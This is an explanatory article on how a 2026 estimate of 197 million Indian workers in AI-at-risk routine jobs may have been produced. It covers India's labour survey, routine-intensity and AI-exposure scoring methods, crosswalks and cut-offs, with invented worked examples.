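# The 2026 estimate that 197 million Indian workers hold jobs at risk from AI automation: how such counts are made and judged

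## What the study reported, and the background needed to read it

In October 2026, Indian news media reported on a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect employment in India. According to the coverage, about 197 million workers hold routine-heavy jobs, which consist mostly of tasks with set, repeatable rules and are at risk of automation. The coverage also said that about 46 million workers could benefit from AI, and that 11.4% of the workforce faces substitution risk, the possibility that AI does the work in place of the worker. Journalists linked the study to the Great Lakes Institute of Management, a business school in Chennai, and to the researchers Vidya Mahambare, Vivek Jadhav and Vishnu Venugopalan.

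People have worried about machines taking jobs for at least two centuries, but attempts to count the jobs at risk, occupation by occupation, are fairly recent. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a paper for the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, trace the worry from the Luddites to a 2017 article in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put a substantial share of US occupations at risk from computers. Researchers usually score every occupation for how far a machine could do its tasks, then add up the number of people working in occupations above a chosen score. The total is closer to a description of the work people do today, combined with a judgement about what machines can do, than to a forecast of layoffs.

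### The press coverage and the missing paper

Pudhari News' *AI Impact on Jobs* (2026), a Marathi-language article of 12 October, reports in its headline that AI automation endangers the jobs of 19.7 crore (197 million) Indian workers. Its summary opens with a milder claim, that India currently has about 197 million jobs that involve routine tasks.

These are different claims. Almost any job involves some routine tasks. A schoolteacher takes the register every morning and copies marks into a ledger at the end of term, yet few people would call teaching a routine job. The claims also differ in timing. In the headline, the jobs are in danger now, whereas the summary counts today's jobs and places AI's effect on them in the future. Translation may add to the confusion, because the Marathi word in the summary, *dainandin*, ordinarily means "daily". Economists use "routine" more narrowly, for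 work that a person could write down as a set of instructions, so a surgeon may operate daily without doing routine work in that sense.

The Pudhari News headline and summary give only the largest of the study's three figures. They leave out its number for workers who might gain and its figure for substitution risk, which was a much smaller share of the workforce. The subheading does mention research on new opportunities as well as challenges, and the article's description mentions the effects on individual states.

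Searches for the authors' names, the institute and the figures found neither the paper nor an English-language report of it, though a repository may well hold a copy that those searches missed. Only the headline numbers, the names and the broad subject are therefore known. The source and year of the employment data, the occupation scores, the cut-off for "at risk" and the definition of a worker who "could benefit" remain unknown. The base of the 11.4% is also unknown, and might be all workers or only those outside farming.

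One of the three researchers has also written about AI and Indian work. In *Are young Indians under or overworked?*, Mahambare and Munjal (2026) used data from India's Time Use survey to show large disparities in the hours that young Indians work. They treat economic growth as a means to productive jobs and better lives, and they asked whether adopting AI could narrow the disparities. That question is more open than whether AI will destroy jobs, and it fits a study that counts possible gains as well as risks. This earlier work gives some sense of the interests behind the study, but it doesn't show how the three researchers arrived at 197 million.

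### India's workforce

Counts of how many Indians work in each occupation usually come from the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), the government's household survey of employment. Interviewers ask a sample of households about each member's work, and statisticians weight the answers to represent the whole population. The National Statistics Office redesigned the survey in 2025. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and generative AI among graduates, uses data from the first round of visits that year, which covers about 449,000 employed people, each representing on average well over a thousand workers.

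Every worker in the file has a three-digit code from India's National Classification of Occupations, which sorts all employment into 130 groups. At that level the Indian codes match the international classification one to one, as *The Privilege of Exposure* notes, so it is fairly easy to attach scores from international research to Indian workers. But the groups are broad. In the international classification, data-entry clerks share a group with typists, and tailors share one with upholsterers and shoemakers. Scoring occupations at this level gives everyone in a group the same score.

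The PLFS also offers several definitions of a worker. *The Privilege of Exposure* counts people by their usual principal activity, roughly what they did for most of the past year. Other tabulations add people who worked only as a sideline, or look just at the past week, so their totals differ. On the weekly measure, the PLFS bulletin for July to September 2025 reported about 560 million people aged 15 and over in work. If the study's 197 million refers to a workforce of about that size, it is about 35% of the total. An 11.4% share would be about 64 million people, which matches neither of the other two figures. The mismatch has to do with how scores are converted into numbers of workers.

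Farming is still by far the largest employer, with 46% of workers in the PLFS for July 2023 to June 2024. Of all workers, about 58% were self-employed, which includes farmers on their own land, shopkeepers, street vendors and the unpaid relatives who help them. About 22% had regular wages or salaries, and the remaining 20% were casual labourers, typically paid by the day.

A "job" in these statistics is often self-employment or unpaid work in a family business. A woman who sews blouses at home for neighbours has a job in the survey's sense, and so does a son who minds the family shop without pay. Neither can be formally dismissed, so if a machine took over their work, the loss would show up as fewer customers or lower earnings, and the survey might still count both as employed. The phrase "197 million jobs at risk" is easy to misread because it suggests payroll jobs, and most Indian workers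 are not on a payroll.

Employment growth needs careful reading for the same reason. *India's Jobs in Transition*, from Ashoka University's Isaac Centre for Public Policy, uses seven waves of the PLFS to examine how many jobs India added from 2018 to 2025, and of what kind. The researchers warn that growth can reflect distress, when people turn to low-productivity self-employment because they can find nothing better. They therefore give more weight to wage work, where employment and pay can rise together, than to shifts in self-employment.

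Estimates of informal work, meaning work without a formal contract or social security, vary widely. *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, puts the number of informal workers at 490 million, which would be nearly nine in ten of a workforce of 560 million. A table from eGrow Foundation, a research group, puts the informal share at 71.7%, or about 400 million people in a workforce of that size. The same table lists more than 310 million people on e-Shram, the labour ministry's register of informal workers, though a count of registrations is different from a survey estimate. Some of the variation probably comes from definitions, such as whether a salaried employee without a pension counts as informal. Still, the first two figures differ by about 90 million workers, close to half of the 197 million said to be at risk. Large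 Indian labour statistics are often this imprecise, and a count of jobs at risk that relies on them is unlikely to be more precise.

The information technology (IT) and outsourcing industry, which dominates public discussion of AI and Indian jobs, is small by comparison. It had 5.4 million jobs in 2023 and contributed 7.5% of GDP, according to the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, as cited by the news site The Federal. Outlook India's *The Transformer* puts the IT workforce at nearly six million. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives the broadest count, over 9 million technology and customer-experience professionals. The customer-experience professionals are mostly people who answer customers' calls and messages.

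Even if all 9 million belonged to the study's at-risk group, they would make up less than 5% of it. The whole service sector had 188 million workers in 2023–24, according to the eGrow Foundation table, which is also fewer than the study's 197 million. Those 188 million include teachers, doctors, managers and many others whose work is not especially routine. So unless the study used a very unusual definition, its count must include many people who work in factories, on building sites or on farms.

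### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Three workers will illustrate the terms: a data-entry clerk in an insurance office, a teacher in a government primary school and a tailor with a small shop.

A task is one activity within a job. An insurance clerk who types the details of claims into a database, checks that policy numbers match and telephones branches about missing papers does at least three tasks. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks that share a single code in official statistics. A tailor who runs a shop in Nagpur and a tailor who alters uniforms for a school have different jobs but the same occupation.

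Ravindran and Srividhya (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, argue that AI rarely replaces a whole job and more often automates some of its tasks. How many it automates depends on the structure of the tasks, the sector, regulation and, especially in India, the cost of access to AI. They base this on cases from outsourcing, manufacturing, small firms, sanitation, finance, law and software engineering. Every job they looked at had changed, through help with particular tasks, a new division of tasks or a new role built around running the machine. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a collection of cases can show how jobs change but not how often they disappear. Firms that have closed a whole department may also be harder to study than firms that have reorganised one.

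IANS's news summary, *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), quotes the paper's scheme of four levels: task, job, occupation and labour-market outcome. The scheme is useful for interpreting the 197 million figure. Evidence that software can enter claims is about tasks, while a statement that 197 million workers hold routine-heavy jobs is about jobs and occupations. Neither establishes whether those workers will end up with lower pay or without work, which is a question about labour-market outcomes.

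Commentators disagree about how quickly the automation of tasks leads to the loss of jobs. The columnist Shankkar Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, holds that AI takes over tasks first and then jobs. He gives Indian examples of AI taking over tasks: software that reads invoices, claims and complaints and drafts the replies, and bots at the lender Bajaj Finance that call customers and close loans. Ravindran and Srividhya would agree that AI takes over tasks, but would say that jobs mostly change rather than disappear.

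### Routine work and exposure to AI

Routine work can be manual, like feeding identical pieces of cloth through a sewing machine, or mental (economists say "cognitive"), like copying claims into a database. The clerk's job is therefore heavy in routine mental work. The teacher spends most of the day explaining, noticing who has not understood and keeping forty children in their seats, so that job is not routine-heavy. The tailor's job is mixed, because hemming trousers is routine but measuring a customer and designing a wedding blouse are not. A tailor who sews only collars on a factory line would have a clearly routine job, even though the occupation code is the same or nearly the same.

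Economists long treated routine work and automatable work as nearly the same, because older machines and programs could only follow rules. Rajmohan (2025), in *Impact of AI on White Collar Indian Work*, describes how this view broke down. Frey and Osborne observed as early as 2013 that programs which learn from large amounts of data could also reach skilled, non-routine jobs. The World Bank similarly wrote in an October 2025 report, quoted by The Federal, that AI may displace "a range of non-routine, white-collar service sector jobs", unlike earlier waves of automation.

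This newer question is about exposure, the extent to which AI could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not they are routine. Exposure does not measure whether anyone will lose a job. The clerk's exposure is high. So is a programmer's, although programming involves a lot of judgement; Outlook India lists computer programmers and data-entry operators among the most exposed occupations. The teacher's exposure is moderate, because AI can write a worksheet but cannot keep order in a classroom. The tailor's is low, since a language model can suggest a pattern but cannot do the physical work.

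Routine-heavy work and work exposed to AI thus overlap but are not the same. A factory tailor who sews collars has a very routine job, but a chatbot poses almost no threat to it. A sewing robot might, but that is a different technology with different costs. *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (IANS, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects less direct disruption from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in manufacturing, construction and mining, because the work there is more physical. These sectors also have a great deal of routine manual labour. If the 197 million are workers in routine-heavy jobs of both kinds, many of them may have little to fear from AI as it now exists. The phrase "at risk from AI automation" would then combine two risks that researchers usually score separately.

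### Substitution risk and complementarity

In an exposed occupation, substitution risk is the possibility that AI does the work in place of the worker, and complementarity is the extent to which AI makes the worker more productive without replacing them. Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026) reports the World Bank's view that AI can both substitute for workers and complement them, and that the balance depends on the type of work and on how far AI can perform or support its tasks.

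The clerk is the standard example of substitution because most of the job is one task, which software that reads scanned claims can do from end to end. Goldman Sachs also ranks clerical support highest for substitution risk, according to IANS. The teacher is the standard example of complementarity. AI can draft tests, translate a lesson into Marathi or suggest exercises for a child who has fallen behind, but the teacher still has to teach. The tailor's job has low exposure to AI, which limits both the threat and the help.

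In practice, the line between substitution and complementarity is less clear. Ravindran and Srividhya, as IANS quotes them, sort Indian jobs into two broad regimes. In one, AI has automated most of the skills in the job and the human mostly checks the result. In the other, the human still drives the work and uses AI as a tool. Suppose the insurance office keeps one clerk to check what the software has entered. AI has in a sense made that clerk far more productive, since one person can now check as many claims as several used to type, but the other clerks may lose their jobs. A researcher who must give the whole occupation a single label has to decide whether this is substitution or complementarity, and such decisions can move tens of millions of workers between "at risk" and "could benefit".

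## Scoring occupations for routine work and for AI

Every count of jobs at risk starts from a list of occupations, each scored for either routine work or exposure to AI. An occupation can rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on the other, so it matters which score the 197 million estimate uses. The phrase "routine-heavy jobs" suggests a routine score, but routine scores alone contain no information about AI.

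### Routine task intensity

The best-known routine score is routine task intensity (RTI), which the economists David Autor and David Dorn used in a 2013 article on low-skill service jobs in the United States. For an occupation k, the formula is

RTI(k) = ln R(k) − ln M(k) − ln A(k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and R, M and A are scores from 0 to 10 for the routine, manual and abstract content of the job. Autor and Dorn took them from the 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government handbook that rated the demands of thousands of jobs. R combines ratings for finger dexterity and for working to set limits and standards. M rates the coordination of eyes, hands and feet, as in driving a bus. A combines ratings for mathematics and for planning and directing work. M therefore covers only physical work that is hard to reduce to rules, while repetitive handwork such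 as stitching identical collars mostly raises R.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tailor scores 9 for routine work, 3 for manual and 2 for abstract, and that a lawyer scores 2, 1 and 8. The tailor's RTI is 2.20 − 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41. The lawyer's is 0.69 − 0 − 2.08 = −1.39.

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so RTI is the logarithm of R ÷ (M × A). It reflects the balance of tasks in a job more than the amount of routine work. An insurance clerk who scores 6 for routine, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract work has an RTI of 1.10, well above the tailor's despite a lower routine score, because the clerk's job involves very little manual or abstract work.

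The treatment of manual work matters more in India than in the United States. A farm labourer who drives bullocks over uneven ground has a high M, and so a low RTI in Autor and Dorn's version. Other economists have counted repetitive movement as routine work, which can give a high routine score to someone who transplants rice seedlings all day. Because 46% of Indian workers are in farming, this choice alone, apart from any judgement about AI, could change a count by tens of millions.

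### Three measures of exposure to AI

In 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, introduced the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which starts from human abilities. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explain the calculation. It links ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension scored 0.89 for translation but only 0.37 for image recognition. The ten ratings for an ability add up to its exposure, X. An occupation's score is a weighted average of X over all the abilities j:

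AIOE(i) = Σ [X(j) × L(j,i) × I(j,i)] ÷ Σ [L(j,i) × I(j,i)]

L is how common the ability is in occupation i, and I is how important it is there. Both come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of nearly 1,000 occupations. If there were only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 6 and finger dexterity with an exposure of 2, a lawyer with weights (L × I) of 9 and 1 would score 5.6. A tailor with weights of 3 and 7 would score 3.2.

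These scores are relative. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Felten and his co-authors standardised the results for 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an occupation is more exposed than most, not that AI can do a particular share of its work. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the index is unsuitable for a headline count of exposed workers. Anyone who uses it to produce such a count has to choose their own cut-off score.

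Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of abilities. The team, mostly from OpenAI, went through O\*NET's 19,265 tasks and asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task got the label E1 if the chatbot alone could do this and E2 if it would need extra software built around the model. All other tasks got E0. The paper then offers three scores for an occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels:

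α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

A clerk with ten equally weighted tasks, two rated E1, five E2 and three E0, would have an exposure of 20% on α, 45% on β and 70% on ζ. The choice of measure also changes national estimates. On the human ratings, 3% of US workers have over half their tasks exposed to the model alone (α), but up to 49% do when the extra software counts in full (ζ).

Most later research uses β. Eloundou and colleagues chose its weight of one half, without measuring it, to reflect the additional investment that such software requires. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much the results depend on the weight by having seven newer models rate the tasks again. They also adjusted a version of their index to match how people actually use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This version counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did with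 the weight at one half, but more with the weight at zero. They call the weight "a choice that no data can settle". That seems right, because the choice depends on whether "exposed" should include software that nobody has built yet.

The original ratings had other weaknesses, most of which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so few had done the jobs they were rating. They mostly rated general activities without knowing which occupations these belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who does it in person, and an online merchant, who needs only a computer. Eloundou and colleagues also note that barbers scored as fairly exposed, because the method ignores how much each task matters to the job, so cutting hair can count for no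 more than keeping the appointment book.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, based its scores partly on a survey of workers. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) started from Poland's official classification, which lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). The researchers asked 1,640 people employed in Poland to rate how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group, which produced 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Polish and international experts then reviewed and adjusted a large sample over several rounds. Finally, an AI model used the results to predict scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for those in ISCO.

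The ILO's 2025 index sorts exposed occupations into four "gradients" of increasing exposure. Most occupations in the highest gradient are clerical. Worldwide, one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest gradient. The ILO's 2023 index used both the average and the spread of task scores within an occupation. The ILO classed a job as open to automation if the average was high and the spread low, as when AI could do nearly all of a clerk's tasks moderately well or better. It expected AI to assist workers whose jobs had a low average and a high spread, such as a manager with one task that AI could do very well and others that it would do badly. NASK, the Polish research institute that built the 2025 index with the ILO, says the index is not meant to predict that jobs will disappear.

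### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

The AIOE and β are both silent on whether AI would replace a worker or help one. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a second score, θ (theta), for complementarity. It draws on parts of O\*NET that describe the setting of a job, and it has six components:

- communication, such as public speaking and talking face to face
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
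- physical conditions, such as working outdoors or close to others
- criticality, meaning the consequences of errors and the freedom and frequency of decisions
- routine, which lowers θ where work is structured or already automated
- skills, for which the measure is how much education and training the job needs

Each component runs from 0 to 100, and θ is their average divided by 100. The adjusted score is

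C-AIOE(i) = AIOE(i) × [1 − (θ(i) − θ_min)]

where θ_min is the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, which belongs to hand cutters and trimmers. They get no discount. The highest θ, 0.78, belongs to oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who keep 53% of their exposure score. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar raw exposure, so say 0.8 for each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lawyer's θ is 0.70 and the telemarketer's 0.45, the adjusted scores are 0.49 and 0.69. (The formula needs a positive scale. Applied to standardised scores, it would raise the exposure of any occupation below the average.)

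Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the components of θ by their own judgement, taking 11 of O\*NET's 57 "work contexts". They left out one component at a time and found that no single one drove the results. A more basic difficulty is that θ largely describes what societies are willing to hand over to machines. Courts may require human lawyers today, but the researchers concede that this protection could weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. They add that a high θ doesn't help a worker who lacks the skills to use AI.

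The study's 46 million workers who "could benefit" presumably come from some measure of this sort, because exposure alone cannot distinguish them from the workers at risk. The routine component also brings back part of the older theory, since two occupations with the same AIOE will have different substitution risks if one involves more structured work.

### Why the two kinds of score disagree

Programs that could only follow rules took over payroll, bookkeeping and repetitive machine control, but not work that people do without being able to explain how. A lawyer cannot write down the rules for a persuasive letter, for example, so for decades programs could not write one. Language models learn from a vast number of existing letters, contracts and programs, so nobody has to write the rules. Their main limits are in work that involves handling physical things or being present in person.

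The tailor scores higher than the lawyer for routine work (an RTI of 0.41 against −1.39) but lower for exposure to AI, because a language model can do much of the lawyer's drafting and research and almost none of the tailor's sewing. Eloundou and colleagues found the same pattern across all US occupations. Their exposure scores were negatively correlated with routine manual work and with exposure to robots, and jobs that rely on writing and programming tended to have high exposure.

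Clerks get high scores for both routine work and AI exposure. *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI*, a note from the Indian think tank Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP), reviews a dashboard on which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model score 342 US occupations from 0 to 10. Customer service representatives and general office clerks scored 9, as did software developers, whose work is far from routine. Janitors, roofers and construction labourers scored 1. Karpathy told the model to give scores of 7 and above only to jobs that someone could do entirely on a computer from a home office. That test has little to do with whether the work follows rules.

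The two kinds of score overlap a good deal in a country with many office workers, but little in India, because fewer than 5% of workers there are clerks, according to Pizzinelli and colleagues. Most Indians with routine jobs are closer to the factory tailor than to the insurance clerk. A count based on routine scores would therefore be large and consist mainly of people who work with their hands, while one based on exposure to language models would be much smaller and consist mainly of desk workers. One would expect the gap between the 197 million and the 11.4% in the news coverage if the first figure came from a routine score and the second from an AI score, though nothing in the coverage confirms this.

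### From American tasks to Indian occupation codes

O\*NET describes American jobs and uses US occupation codes. To apply its scores to India, researchers need a crosswalk, a table that matches one system's codes to another's. They usually convert the US codes to ISCO and then to India's National Classification of Occupations. The ISCO and Indian codes match at three digits, so the difficult step is the first, because one ISCO code often corresponds to several US codes.

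When several American scores applied to one occupation, Pizzinelli and colleagues took a simple average, and found that weighting by US employment gave almost the same result. A Danish study of chatbot use instead kept only occupations with a clean match, which avoided the averaging but left out part of the workforce. For India the averaging goes further than elsewhere, because the employment survey records only three-digit groups. If a group contains three occupations of equal size with exposures of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, everyone in it gets 0.4. This moves extreme scores towards the middle, and can put a whole group on one side of a cut-off when only a third of its members belong there.

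*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere's research lab, points out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people who label images and correct text so that companies can train AI. Firms often send this work to poorer countries. Researchers who use O\*NET to score Indian data labellers have to give them the score of a similar occupation, and readers can't see the resulting error in the total.

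Even a perfect crosswalk would assume that people with the same job title do the same work. Pizzinelli and colleagues defend this assumption, arguing that a different level of equipment is unlikely to change an occupation's essential activities, and that where it does, the worker usually gets a different code. For instance, a factory worker with hardly any machinery counts as a manufacturing labourer, not a machine operator. Hurulle and Ekanayake find the assumption easier to accept for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on soil, climate and the tools they can get. They also doubt that a paediatrician in a poorer Asian country, with more patients and fewer resources, does the same tasks as one in the United States.

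Evidence on what workers do supports the doubters. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* adjusts for the tasks that people in each country perform. It finds that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, largely because they do different tasks within the same occupations. A related working paper, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributes about 47% of the variation between countries to task content, with the biggest differences in highly skilled occupations. It explains these differences mainly by how intensively people use computers and other digital technology. An accountant who keeps a trader's books on paper has fewer tasks that a chatbot could take over than one who uses a spreadsheet. American scores are therefore likely to overstate the AI exposure of India's professionals.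 They may well understate how routine those professionals' work is, since professionals in poorer countries tend to do more routine work than people with the same title in rich ones.

The ILO index is a useful check because it does not use American task descriptions. *The Privilege of Exposure*, the study of Indian graduates, scored India's 130 occupation groups with the AIOE, β and the ILO index. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.92 between the two American measures and 0.81 to 0.83 between each of them and the ILO index. So the choice of index makes little difference to the broad ranking. But all three describe workers in America or Poland, and comparing them would not reveal an error they share. Hurulle and Ekanayake recommend that national statistics offices collect their own task data, starting with small studies of selected sectors if money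 is short. CSEP likewise suggests an exposure analysis for India's non-farm workforce.

### Ratings made by language models

Rating nearly 20,000 tasks by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers now mostly use language models, but the ratings depend on which model they use. Lund and colleagues report an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who gave Eloundou's instructions to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. If the lowest were 15%, the highest would be 54%, and any count based on a fixed cut-off would differ greatly between those two models.

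The disagreement is sometimes narrower. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rate 17,951 tasks on how well AI could learn them. GLM-5.3's ratings averaged 33.6, and the other two models' averaged 29.2 and 29.8. Unlike Eloundou's instructions, the paper's instructions told the models to first screen out tasks that AI cannot do for physical reasons. A clear rule like this probably brings the models' ratings closer together.

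The new scores also had a correlation of about 0.91 to 0.92 with β, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that passed the physical screen. Much of the agreement between exposure measures therefore comes from separating physical work from everything else. The measures rate lawyers as more exposed than roofers, but they are much less reliable for comparing lawyers with accountants. The high correlations across Indian occupation groups may have the same explanation.

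Older measures agree even less. Frank and colleagues, cited by Lund and colleagues, compared a decade of scores and found them weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. Some of those scores were about earlier technologies, so some disagreement is natural. Frank and colleagues also found that several scores together predicted unemployment risk much better than any one alone.

The choice of AI model can affect a count of workers in two ways. A model that gives higher scores to all occupations changes the total but leaves their ranking mostly intact. Other errors are concentrated in particular jobs. The scores from Yin and colleagues' three models differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix physical and mental work. The second group includes shopkeepers who serve customers, lift sacks and keep accounts, and India has a great many shopkeepers. Hurulle and Ekanayake give a smaller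 example from a study by Dominski and Lee, in which Claude's scores placed interior designers among the 40 occupations with the largest rise in exposure and ChatGPT's did not.

CSEP objects that a language model asked to score jobs tends to repeat the prevailing story about AI. Karpathy's dashboard is an extreme case, since a single model scored each occupation from a general description rather than task by task. CSEP also notes that the scores omit regulation and the possibility that cheaper services will attract more customers. These omissions matter if readers take the scores as forecasts of job losses, which Karpathy warns against.

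### Scores from 2023 to 2025

Eloundou and colleagues had people rate tasks against the chatbots of early 2023, which could not browse the web or operate office software. The instructions treated image capabilities as an addition. Mouchel and colleagues describe to their models a system that plans, browses and works in ordinary office programs with the same access as the worker. Researchers still use the old ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, a study of working conditions published in November 2026, relies mainly on GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and on the AIOE from 2021.

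Newer scores can also depend on older ones. Anthropic publishes a measure of how much people use Claude for each O\*NET task, but Mouchel and colleagues explain that it counts a task as used only if the task's 2023 score was at least 0.5, so it isn't an independent check on the 2023 scores. If GPT-4 rated a task E0 in 2023, the measure stays at zero however often people now use Claude for it.

The effect of a score's age is clearest for work done on a screen. Hurulle and Ekanayake report Dominski and Lee's estimates that AI could handle about 50% of a customer service representative's tasks in late 2022 and about 80% two years later. Much of the change in β comes from tasks that move from E2 to E1 when they no longer need extra software, because each then counts fully instead of by half. A call-centre job with 20% of its tasks in E1 and 60% in E2 has a β of 0.5. If half of the E2 tasks move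 to E1, β rises to 0.65, although the worker's tasks are the same. A count that uses the 2023 scores is therefore likely to understate the exposure of India's call centres and back offices.

A fresh rating would not necessarily raise every score. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports new ratings of the tasks by newer models, which were given recent evidence about AI and facts about each workplace. As expected, fewer tasks depended on extra software than in 2023, but considerably more had no exposure at all. The researchers attribute this to the workplace facts, which made the models less likely to predict time savings in jobs that require someone to be there in person. Because so many Indian jobs require this, newer scores could lower the national total while raising the scores of office workers.

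Autor and Dorn's routine ratings are far older, describing American jobs in 1977, when clerks filed paper and typed letters. Computers have since taken over many of the most routine parts of office work, in India as elsewhere, and a bank clerk today probably spends more time on customers' questions than the old rating implies. An Indian count that used those ratings would class some clerks' jobs as highly routine because of tasks they no longer do.

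## Turning scores into a number of workers

To turn occupation scores into a headline figure such as 197 million, researchers count the workers in occupations that score above a chosen cut-off. The total also depends on which workers they include in the count (the base). Changing either the cut-off or the base can change the total by far more than the survey's sampling error.

### Survey weights and the base

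Researchers count workers using the PLFS's survey weights. If the sample contained three tailors with weights of 900, 1,400 and 1,700, they would represent 4,000 tailors in the country. Researchers add up the weights for each occupation code, then add the totals for the codes above the cut-off.

Some researchers take only percentages from the survey and get the population size elsewhere. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy (ICPP), for instance, multiplies the survey's shares by census population projections. India's last full census was in 2011, so errors in the projections have had a long time to grow. If the projections were 2% too high, a count of 197 million should be 193 million.

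Sampling error is small too. The 2025 file covers about 449,000 employed people, and in a simple random sample of that size, a share of 35% would have a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, or less than a million workers. The PLFS samples clusters of neighbouring households, which widens the margin, but probably only to a few million workers.

The choice of which workers to count makes a bigger difference. ICPP counts people aged 15 to 59 who worked in the past week. In 2025 these workers made up 56.2% of the age group, and the 300 million who worked outside farming made up 34.4%. Those figures imply an age group of about 872 million people and a workforce of about 490 million. The official weekly total for workers aged 15 and over is about 560 million, and the age limit alone probably explains most of the 70 million difference.

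### A worked example

Suppose that a country has 100 million workers in six occupations, each with scores from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Routine score | AI exposure | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Building labourers | 15 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tailors | 12 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Shop workers | 18 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
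| Clerks | 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Teachers | 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With a cut-off of 0.50 on the routine score, everyone except the farmers and teachers counts as having a routine-heavy job, a total of 50 million workers. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 removes the shop workers and leaves 32 million. Lowering it to 0.45 adds the farmers and raises the total to 90 million.

India has 130 occupation groups instead of six, so most small changes to the cut-off would move fewer people across it. But a few farming and labouring groups are so large that the total could jump by tens of millions if one of them crossed the cut-off. A careful study therefore reports its count at several cut-offs.

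Researchers often count an occupation as exposed to AI if its score is above average, but the average can be taken across occupations or across workers. The simple average of the six occupations' scores is 0.37, and only clerks and teachers are above it, a total of 15 million workers. Weighting each occupation by its number of workers lowers the average to 0.24, because most people in this country do low-scoring manual work. Shop workers are then above average too, which raises the total to 33 million.

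Under an above-average rule, the total also doesn't depend on how capable AI is. If every exposure score in the table were half as high, the average would halve too, and the same 33 million people would be above it. Under a fixed rule, such as "AI could do more than half of the tasks", the total can rise as AI improves.

The last step is to divide the 33 million by complementarity. With a cut-off of 0.50, the 10 million teachers could benefit from AI, and the 23 million shop workers and clerks face substitution risk. Lowering the cut-off to 0.43 moves the shop workers into the group that could benefit, which grows to 28 million and leaves 5 million at risk.

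With the original cut-offs, the country has 50 million workers in routine-heavy jobs, 23 million facing substitution risk and 10 million who could benefit. Adding these figures together would make no sense, because the shop workers and clerks are in both of the larger groups. The other 27 million workers in routine-heavy jobs are building labourers and tailors, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. The farmers are in none of the groups.

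### The base and cut-off in the Great Lakes study

Makhana Mornings' *India’s AI skills challenge looks different across cities and villages* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes an October white paper from Great Lakes' Centre for Finance and Economics Research. The white paper is very probably the study behind the headlines, although the article mentions neither the three researchers nor the 197 million. The article also fills several gaps in the other coverage.

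According to Makhana Mornings, the researchers used the 2025 PLFS and counted employed people aged 15 to 64, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. They left out street vendors and workers in related sales and service jobs because they lacked a necessary task measure for this group. Their scores come from American task descriptions, and an occupation counts as exposed if its tasks overlap more than average with what AI can do. By this rule, 48.3% of urban workers and 15.0% of rural workers are exposed. These figures include workers whom AI could assist, who make up 15.8% of urban and 4.3% of rural workers.

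Checking the 46 million against these percentages requires a guess at the share of workers who live in urban areas. If a third do, then 8.1% of all workers are in the subset that AI could assist, and 46 million would be 8.1% of a workforce of about 566 million. If 30% do, the subset is 7.8% of all workers and the workforce is about 594 million. Both totals are close to the usual figures for the Indian workforce. This suggests that the white paper and the newspaper reports describe the same study, and that the 46 million are workers in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity.

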